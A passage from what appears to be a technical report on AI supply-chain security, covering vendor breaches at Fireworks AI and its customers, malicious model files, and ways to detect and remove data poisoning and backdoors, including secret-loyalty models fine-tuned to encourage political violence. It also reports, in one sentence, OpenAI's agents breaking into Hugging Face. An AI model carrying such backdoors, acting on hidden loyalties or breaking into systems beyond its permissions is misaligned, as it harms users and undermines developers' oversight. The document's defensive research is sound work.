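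The defender in this argument already has examples with and without the trigger, which a developer who suspects nothing will not have. Kaneko's result also does not cover poisoned text written using a secret key or backdoors written directly into the weights. A hired trainer can edit the weights, but an annotator cannot.

### What partners can learn from each other's data

In federated learning the records stay in the hospital, but the updates it sends to the coordinator can reveal them. Suppose one part of a model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are a patient's weight in kilograms and number of daily medicines. Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes with z. The gradients for w₁, w₂ and b are then gx₁, gx₂ and g. If a hospital trains on a single patient who weighs 80 kilograms and takes 3 medicines, and g is 0.2, it sends 16, 0.6 and 0.2. The coordinator can divide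 the first two numbers by the third to get 80 and 3.

Training on many patients at once mixes their numbers, so simple division no longer recovers them. Text can also leak through the table of vectors in which a language model looks up each word. If the model uses the table only for input, the gradient is zero for every word that did not occur, so a non-zero entry for a rare surname shows that the surname was in the hospital's records. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest coordinator can learn more by sending out a model whose weights make some of its parts respond to only one record at a time.

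Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, lets the coordinator learn the sum of all updates without seeing any one of them. This makes it much harder to trace a record to a hospital. It also prevents the coordinator from computing a median, running Krum or rejecting a suspicious update in the ordinary way, since these all require the separate updates. The hospitals must therefore either decide whether they worry more about the coordinator or about each other, or use more elaborate cryptography that checks updates while they are hidden.

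Poisoning can also make another party's data easier to extract. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes how an attacker can test whether a partner's data contains a particular record. The attacker contributes several copies of the record with a wrong label. If the partner has the genuine record, it is the only example that contradicts the mislabeled copies, so it has an unusually large effect on the model. The attacker then checks how confident the trained model is in the correct label. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made such tests ten to a hundred times more effective.

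Cryptography that hides every party's data during training does not prevent this attack, because the attacker only contributes data and queries the finished model, as any partner may. The attacker needs to know most of the record beforehand, so a hospital could use the method to confirm that a person it already has a file on was also a patient elsewhere, but could less easily discover the files of people it has never heard of.

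## Shared software, model hubs and cloud services

Most developers share suppliers with companies they have never dealt with. Two hospitals in different countries may install the same Python library, start from the same public model and rent processors from the same cloud company. An intruder who compromises any of these may be able to reach both hospitals. Mercor's attacker got in this way, through malicious releases of LiteLLM.

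Two hospitals that share a cloud supplier are not necessarily less safe, because a large cloud company can afford better security staff than a hospital can. But the security of the supplier's customers tends to fail at the same time, and attackers have reason to put far more effort into breaking into a supplier that serves thousands of companies.

### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies and trains custom versions on their data. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify among them when it raised money in July at a valuation of $17.5 billion.

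On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' public statements. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include API keys, which work like passwords for another company's service. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

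On 9 November, Fireworks reported wider damage, including access to billing information and, for a limited number of customers, to secrets, datasets and unfinished models. It also disclosed a second intrusion. Attackers had broken into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to run their own program on those machines. 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks then suspended some self-service dataset uploads and downloads and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment.

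Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the datasets and unfinished models. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the early October intrusion, while Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, attributes it to the one on 24 October. The difference matters to customers who uploaded datasets between the two intrusions.

Fireworks has linked the attacks to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this attribution is Fireworks' own. Fireworks has not explained how its credentials were first compromised.

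### What happened to Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. They had given it different kinds of access, so they lost different things.

| Customer | What Fireworks could reach | What the attacker obtained | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A cloud storage area that Uber had built for its vendor | Drivers' licence details | How many drivers, in total |
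| Notion | Chats sent for automatic classification, and requests to open models | Chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces | Why Fireworks still had the transcripts |
| Cursor | Recordings of coding agents, in read-only storage | The recordings and some credentials in them | When the attacker obtained Cursor's key |

The attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse and began to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. According to David, Uber's alerts did not go off because the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials. Filings in three states list about 7,870 people, but Bot Mutiny reports that Uber has given no total.

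Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had used Fireworks to categorize customers' conversations with its chatbot. Notion stresses in its notice that the transcripts carried no labels showing who wrote them. The lack of labels helps only if people kept names and passwords out of their chats. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion later found exposed API keys for other companies' services. Cornelißen adds that the exposed data included material some customers had volunteered for training experiments.

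Notion and Fireworks give different accounts of why Fireworks had the chats. According to Cornelißen, Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, but Notion learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says its inference service retains nothing by default and was unaffected. These statements could both be true if Notion's jobs ran on another service or under different settings, but neither company has publicly confirmed this. Notion had its data at Fireworks deleted on 3 November, ten days after the second intrusion, but this could not remove any copies the attacker had already made.

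### From reading data to changing software

Cursor makes a popular programming tool with built-in AI agents. The company's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the steps of a breach that began with stolen training data and ended with malicious software on Cursor's extension marketplace.

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored recordings of coding agents at work, which it had permission to use for training. The attacker obtained the key and copied recordings.
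2. A few recordings contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff relied on.
3. In those tools the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

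The first key gave the attacker read-only access. If it had also allowed writing, the attacker could have edited the recordings and poisoned the training data directly. The read-only setting prevented changes to that storage, but it could not contain the attack because the files held keys to other systems. Removing keys and passwords from training data therefore protects integrity as well as confidentiality.

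The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Cursor explained in its first account of the incident, *Security notice*, that the extension collected details of the user's computer and tried to set up a permanent remote login for the attacker. The login failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor initially identified one malicious version and had no evidence that others were affected, but two weeks later it listed a second.

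Cursor says the attacker never reached the separate system it uses to release its main application. No company has reported altered training data or model weights because of the incident. But if the remote login had worked on the computer of someone who writes training code, the attacker could have changed which examples the code loads or where it saves the model.

David cautions that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents. Cursor blames a key that Fireworks exposed, but has not said which of the two October breaches exposed it.

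### Stolen keys and broad permissions

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents by 30 October and added three more over the next four days. The attackers searched for stored environment variables, especially keys to AI services. No single flaw or supplier connected all the attacks. One victim, the hosting company Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

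Researchers at the security firm Wiz tracked two stolen keys belonging to corporate customers of a breached platform. The thief tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep through several organisations' keys, and later used one of them to make about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours. Fireworks took three days to notify Uber, so a customer who waits for a vendor's warning before cancelling a key may act far too late.

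These thieves mostly wanted to sell access to models. Investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Such a thief has little reason to poison a model, but could sell a key to someone who wants to poison one.

An attacker who controls a vendor's account can also get into customers' accounts without stealing the customers' keys. Customers of the data-processing company Qubole had created roles, or sets of permissions, in their Amazon cloud accounts and configured them to trust Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an attacker with Qubole's credentials used these roles to enter several customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October, then collected secrets and read stored files.

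The harm an attacker can do with a vendor's access to a customer's cloud account depends on what the customer allowed. If a hospital lets a vendor read only one folder of anonymised records, an intruder at the vendor can copy that folder. If the hospital lets the vendor manage all its storage because that is easier to set up, the intruder can replace the training data or delete the finished model.

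### Isolation between customers on shared machines

A cloud company often runs several customers' jobs on one computer. It can give each customer a virtual machine with its own operating system, or a container, which packages a program with its files but shares the computer's operating system with other containers. Containers are cheaper and start faster, but a flaw in the shared software can let one customer reach another's data.

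In 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs). When a container started, this software ran a setup program that had full control of the computer and accepted environment variables from the container. A cloud customer could set one of these variables to make the program load a malicious file. Three lines of container instructions were enough to take over the machine and access any other customers' data and models on it. Nvidia has fixed the flaw.

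GPUs can also leak data. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. A program could read data that the previous program on the same GPU had left there, and the researchers recovered enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. The Nvidia GPUs they tested did not have this flaw.

In a 2025 attack called GPUHammer, researchers at the University of Toronto changed data in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU. Their program accessed certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flipped. A model stores each weight as a string of bits, some of which form an exponent that sets the number's size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One flip cut an image classifier's accuracy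 from 80% to 0.1%.

A hospital would notice damage on that scale immediately, and the researchers did not use the method to plant a backdoor. They found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU. On the A6000, error correction also stops single bit flips but slows the GPU down. Flaws in container software are probably a greater danger to someone renting GPUs, because they can let an attacker take over the whole machine and make precise changes to the data or the weights.

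### ByteDance's intern

Isolation between customers does not stop sabotage by an employee with authorized access. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Anonymous posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

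The posts also alleged that the intern had hidden code in shared model files, and that this code ran when colleagues loaded the files, making their training results fluctuate. ByteDance's statement did not confirm the method. If the allegation is true, the colleagues could have spent weeks looking for mistakes in their own work, because training runs often fail without sabotage.

### Why loading a model can run code

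The method alleged at ByteDance is technically plausible. Many programs save models with pickle, a standard Python format. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction can call almost any function on the computer. A file can therefore download a program that steals passwords while also loading a normal set of weights, so the person who opens it sees a working model.

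Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has by default blocked most instructions embedded in a model file from running when it loads the file. Older versions and other programs may still run them. Safetensors, a format that the model hub Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A Safetensors file begins with a list of each weight table's name, size and position, and the rest is plain numbers.

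Safetensors does not show whether a model's weights are the right ones. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while its other answers stayed almost unchanged. The company uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out one letter of the original developer's name, EleutherAI. The model would have given the same false answer whether it was stored as a Safetensors file or a pickle file, even with a valid signature from the uploader.

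A download with a safe weights file may also include unsafe code. Some models need Python code from the same download, and a user who agrees to run it lets the publisher execute arbitrary code on the user's machine, as a malicious pickle file would. A user can also get the wrong model despite spelling its name correctly. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that if an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the name and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement.

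### How common malicious files are

By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories (collections of model files) on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. The share that would harm a user must be much smaller, because scanners flag any instruction that could be dangerous. JFrog, which makes another scanner, said in March 2025 that closer analysis could remove 96% of the existing scanners' false alarms. It also found 25 malicious models that those scanners had missed.

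Attackers can exploit the way scanners read files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models whose pickle files had malicious instructions at the start and an error further on. The hub's scanner did not flag them as unsafe, but a computer that loaded the files ran the malicious instructions before it reached the error.

None of these counts include models with altered weights, which file scanners do not look for. The counts also do not measure how many people opened the malicious files, and one such file in a model that thousands of companies use could do more harm than hundreds in repositories nobody visits.

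A break-in at a model hub could affect even its most careful publishers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which many developers depend on, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). However, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Outside testers

Different developers also use the same firms to test their models. A firm testing for dangerous abilities may receive an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and must run it where it cannot harm anyone else's computers. If the firm accidentally leaves its test environment connected to the internet, several developers' models could reach real systems.

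Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported in August that incidents at the three companies involved the same testing firm, and linked the incidents to weaknesses in containment. The shared vendor is not enough to establish that the incidents had the same cause, because each developer may have chosen its own test settings, and a firm that tests many of the most capable models is more likely to be present when one of them misbehaves.

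Testing services can also expose their customers through stolen keys. According to SecurityWeek, hackers broke into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI systems, in May 2026 and probably gained access to the keys its customers use to reach AI models. The first Fireworks breach also exposed secrets in evaluation jobs. An evaluation job needs working keys to the systems it tests, so even a developer with a closely guarded training cluster may have left a copy of its keys with the company that evaluates its models.

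## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

An intruder who gets in through a vendor, a software library or a cloud company may alter data or weights. The developer can look for signs of tampering in the data before training, the model's progress during training, the finished model's answers, and its weights and internal activity. Searching early is most useful, because a poisoned document is very easy to delete before training, while removing a backdoor from a finished model may require training it again.

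### Screening the data

Pretraining text is hard to screen because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a calculation based on the backdoor that Souly and colleagues created with 250 documents. At 1,150 tokens each, the documents contain 287,500 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much for the same amount to get through:

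287,500 / (1 − 0.999) = 287.5 million tokens

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in all. The attacker's 287.5 million tokens would be 0.00029% of the training data. If a filter caught 99% of the poisoned tokens, the attacker would need to submit about 29 million.

The attack is harder than the tiny percentage makes it look. That percentage amounts to 250,000 documents, which the attacker has to publish where the developer will collect them. A person would need a chatbot to write that many.

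The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough at this scale. The hypothetical model is nearly 400 times larger than the largest Souly and colleagues tested, and their backdoor only made models output gibberish. The pretraining attack that made an AI agent run a malicious command used about 500,000 documents, and an attacker facing the same filter would need 500 million.

A further assumption is that each poisoned document independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. In practice, an attacker's documents resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or hardly any. An attacker who can test drafts against a copy of the filter until half of them pass needs only 500 documents. Phantom Transfer got past filters even when their operators knew how the attack worked. Adding a second filter may not help much. Two filters that each catch 99% of poisoned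 documents let through one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 100 if they miss the same documents.

The calculation underestimates the filter's value when the trigger is crude, though. A developer who had caught 249,750 documents containing the same strange phrase could find the other 250 with a text search.

Banerjee and Aarne assume no false alarms, but they note that real filters have many. The 100 trillion tokens would fill about 87 billion documents of this length. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 87 million of them along with the 250,000 poisoned documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person more than 700 years, so the developer would have to delete them all unread. This would remove only 0.1% of the harmless text, but the loss would probably fall on material that resembles poison, such as discussions of computer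 security.

Purchased data is much easier to screen than web text. In a vendor's batch of 2,000 examples, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 20 harmless ones, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. Developers can therefore use a far stricter filter for fine-tuning data than for web text, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that they vet purchased data less strictly.

### Watching the training run

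Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and record the loss (average prediction error) at each one. A sudden jump in the loss can reveal crude tampering, such as random noise added to the weights. Poisoned text that makes up a few millionths of the dataset has almost no effect on the average error, so the loss is unlikely to reveal it.

Testing the checkpoints' behaviour is more promising. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights a simple backdoor that made it declare its love for a certain politician whenever a prompt contained "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. At about 1,024 examples, the model also made the declaration in response to 21% of prompts without the trigger, but by 16,000 examples this had fallen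 to 1%. It apparently learned the response first and learned to confine it to the trigger later. A tester who sampled the model at about 1,024 examples would therefore have seen the fault without knowing the trigger.

This evidence comes from one small model with one backdoor, and the backdoor may misfire less often when the poisoned data is spread more thinly. But checkpoint tests are easy to automate, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend running them throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the developer can also log the model's actions. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, a log of network connections would have revealed the calls to the attacker's server.

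### Testing the finished model from outside

A black-box test, which uses only the model's answers, can reveal a bias that appears in ordinary use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a released model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Lamerton and Roger's main experiment, by contrast, concerned a loyalty that appears only in rare conversations.

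Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism that would help one politician, but only when the user had already expressed extreme views in favour of that politician. The dataset contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user expressed such views and the assistant encouraged the user. In others, the user expressed no extreme views or expressed ones that favoured a different politician, and the assistant refused. A penalty during training kept the models close to the originals in ordinary chats.

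The three models, from smallest to largest, encouraged the user in 70%, 69.5% and 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. The loyalty was this narrow because the training data included refusals. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them encouraged the user in 22% and 19% of these two kinds of conversations, respectively.

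Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed sets of prompts:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalties.
- They wrote the start of a revealing answer and had the model continue it.
- They did the same with the start of a private planning note.
- They removed the chat format and had the model continue plain text.
- They had the model write both sides of a conversation.

Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. No answer revealed the loyalty when the auditor only suspected that the model had a hidden goal or a secret loyalty, or even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated it, a total of 1,350 answers from the three models. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the highest detection rate was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-weight model directly, and eight of the 15 combinations of model and method still found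 nothing.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. It then drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-weight model gave similar-looking answers in 70%, so a disturbing answer is weak evidence unless it is compared with the original model's answers. In a separate test of the 7-billion-weight model with the fixed prompts, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about the right politician and 4 to 8% of answers about each of four others.

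An auditor could in principle compare every plausible beneficiary in this way. With 1,000 names, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take two million conversations, and the 100 conditions might still not include the right one.

The models were hard to catch partly because their loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. That unreliability would also make the loyalty harder for an attacker to use. Other hidden behaviours are easier to find without looking inside the model. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, and AI investigators did best overall with tools that only prompted the model. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped in some cases, but the investigators often failed to use evidence the tools had found.

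### What a data monitor found

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on datasets that diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poison fraction of the fine-tuning data | Activation rate | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them |
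|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

Random samples of this size should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations each time. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable at these fractions.

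The same rates would give much worse results at a poison fraction of 0.1%. Among 100,000 conversations, the monitor would flag about 40 of the 100 poisoned ones and 2,000 harmless ones, so investigators would have to read about 50 flagged conversations to find one that was poisoned. The samples are too small to estimate these rates precisely. The poison was also unusually easy to recognise because it openly encouraged violence, and a monitor would be less likely to flag a chatbot for recommending one brand of painkiller.

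Dilution did not weaken the loyalty much, but each of the three runs included about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few hundred examples could create such a loyalty.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A developer who has the model's weights can try to find the backdoor's trigger. Trying every possible string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft avoid most of this search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training examples.

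One scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often closely resembles a training example. The model reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner produces 510 such texts with different settings, groups similar ones and picks out the fragments that recur.

It then places each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

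L(x) = average over p of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer]

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low total is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model links the words of the prompt to the fragment. It is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next word. It is 2.3 when ten words are equally likely and zero when one word is certain, as it nearly is when a trigger demands a fixed reply. The last part falls when the fragment makes the model's normal answer improbable.

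Finally, the scanner tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts and measures whether the answers change in ways that suggest a backdoor. It does not need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate ones. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words could set off backdoors.

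The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 14,000 false alarms across the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI scanned on Hugging Face.

The scanner's last step, recognising a successful trigger, limits it more. In one task the scanner looked for repetitive answers, and in the other it used a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that recommends a painkiller to night-shift workers would need a different test, which the person running the scanner would have to think of. Its trigger would also be a topic that users can phrase in many ways. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences.

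Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own. Their method doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how far the two models differ:

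s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the internal activity at one layer. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. For this model, 518 groups of prompts were ranked using a variant of the score that compares only the direction of h. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and random order gives 0.18. For a copy of the sleeper agent backdoor, whose trigger is a meaningless tag, the ranking scored only 0.40, where random order gives 0.17.

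The prompts that differ most are leads to investigate. They are useful only if the test prompts come close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts that did, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran from 2020. Its organisers built sets of clean and backdoored models, kept some secret, and had competing teams work out which ones had backdoors. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but needs similar models for comparison and works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the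 backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially in later rounds with larger models.

Many detectors depended on the details of the round they were built for, and adapting one from images to language took substantial new work. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like triggers. For example, an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit that without poisoning any data.

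The results for unreliable backdoors are the most worrying, because an attacker whose model has millions of users may be content with a backdoor that works a third of the time. The organisers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. Four detectors had a perfect 1.0 in a language-model round, but their results varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05.

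TrojAI left models with more than about 7 billion weights largely untested. Detection also has limits that engineering cannot remove. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple models even from someone who can read all the weights.

### Probes and interpretability tools

A linear probe is a very simple detector of what a model is doing. It multiplies each number in the internal activity h at one layer by a weight from a list w, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score, w · h + b. The developer chooses w and b so that the score is high when the model is misbehaving and low otherwise.

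In TrojAI's tests on language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Those probes were trained on examples of the backdoor at work, which a developer who suspects nothing will not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on sleeper agents in which probes had AUCs above 0.99 even when trained on general pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

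A probe can react only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before release. If a user happens to type the trigger, the probe can stop the answer, but running it on a million prompts without the trigger does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to explain how a backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features found with sparse autoencoders identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features stopped it, and activating some produced French or German without any trigger. A developer who disables the feature that recognises a trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact.

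Nobody has yet shown that such tools can find a subtle loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from Forethought, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists this as an open question.

### Tracing bad behaviour to a supplier

Once a developer knows what a model does wrong, it can look for the data responsible. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if a training example counted for slightly more. Let f measure the bad behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer. The influence of example z is

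I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss on z fastest, and ∇f is the same for f. H describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. If the formula gives a large positive value, giving z more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

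A developer that has kept batch numbers can add up the attribution scores for each supplier. A high total is a reason to suspect a supplier but doesn't prove that it poisoned the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on one type of attribution method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. This could matter in a lawsuit between a developer and a supplier.

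Retraining without the suspect batch gives better evidence, and for fine-tuning it is often affordable. Testing five suppliers takes five runs, each leaving out one supplier's batch. The results can still mislead if two batches contain poison. If either batch is enough to create the backdoor, removing only one leaves the backdoor in place, and both suppliers look innocent. If the backdoor needs both, as in some of the attacks by Sanderson and colleagues, removing either one eliminates it, and the developer may blame one supplier and keep buying from the other.

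Attribution can also help attackers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites a method that uses influence functions to choose which training examples to alter. The method changed image models reliably, but its effects on language models faded with longer training.

### Removing a backdoor

The surest remedy is to delete the poisoned data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. This may take little work if the poison was in a purchased fine-tuning batch, but could mean repeating most of the training if it was in the pretraining text. Developers would therefore like to repair the finished model instead.

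One approach to removing a backdoor, gradient ascent, trains the model to do badly on the poisoned examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that the trigger often stays active afterward and produces a different wrong response. The usual test checks only for the original response, so it would count this as a success. The paper proposes training on pairs of inputs that are identical except for the trigger, and rewarding the model for treating both alike.

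Removing a backdoor by retraining the model on triggered inputs with correct labels requires knowing the trigger, and a reconstructed trigger may not be enough. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers found substitute triggers and retrained image classifiers on them with the correct labels. Three of the four attacks on one standard dataset still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

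Other methods do not require the developer to know the trigger. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains it to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which this removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to remove one known backdoor can also weaken others if the backdoors shift the model's internal activity in similar ways. A developer could therefore plant a few harmless backdoors and remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's too, though the attacker's may be too different for this to work.

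TrojAI's organisers concluded that nobody can yet guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor without damaging the model. A developer who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model would usually do better to discard the model and use another.

### Matching the method to the poison

| Kind of poison | Most useful method | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples in purchased data | A model as filter, then human review | The dataset |
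| A fixed trigger with a fixed response | Tests at checkpoints, or a trigger scanner | The training run for checkpoints; the weights for a scanner |
| A trigger based on meaning | Comparison with a clean model, and probes during use | The weights and internal activity |
| A bias on ordinary questions | Black-box tests | The model's answers |
| A loyalty that rarely activates | Screening the data; black-box comparisons if there is a suspect | The dataset, or the answers and a good guess |
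| A preference hidden in innocent-looking text | Training with and without the supplier's batch, then testing for likely preferences | The dataset and the means to retrain |

Only the developer can use all of these methods. A vendor can screen its own batch but cannot see how it will combine with another supplier's. A hospital that downloads a model can scan the weights and attach a probe, but usually has no training data to search. A hospital that uses the model over the internet can examine only its answers, which are the weakest evidence against a narrow backdoor.

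An outside auditor's options depend on what the developer provides. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that complete, tamper-proof records of the training data would greatly strengthen the defenders, and predicts that auditing only the finished model will eventually be insufficient. Lamerton and Roger's results support this for loyalties that the data states openly. An auditor with access to the training conversations could have found the politician's name by reading a few that the monitor flagged, but an auditor with only the model would have had to guess it.

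## Controlling access and proving where data and models came from

A record of where training data came from is of little use if an intruder could have changed the data or the record without anyone noticing. Developers can use mostly ordinary computer security to limit who can access each batch of data at each stage and to keep evidence of what those people did. Proving that a finished model came from the declared data and nothing else is much harder, and the public demonstrations so far involve models far smaller than today's best.

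### One batch, from order to release

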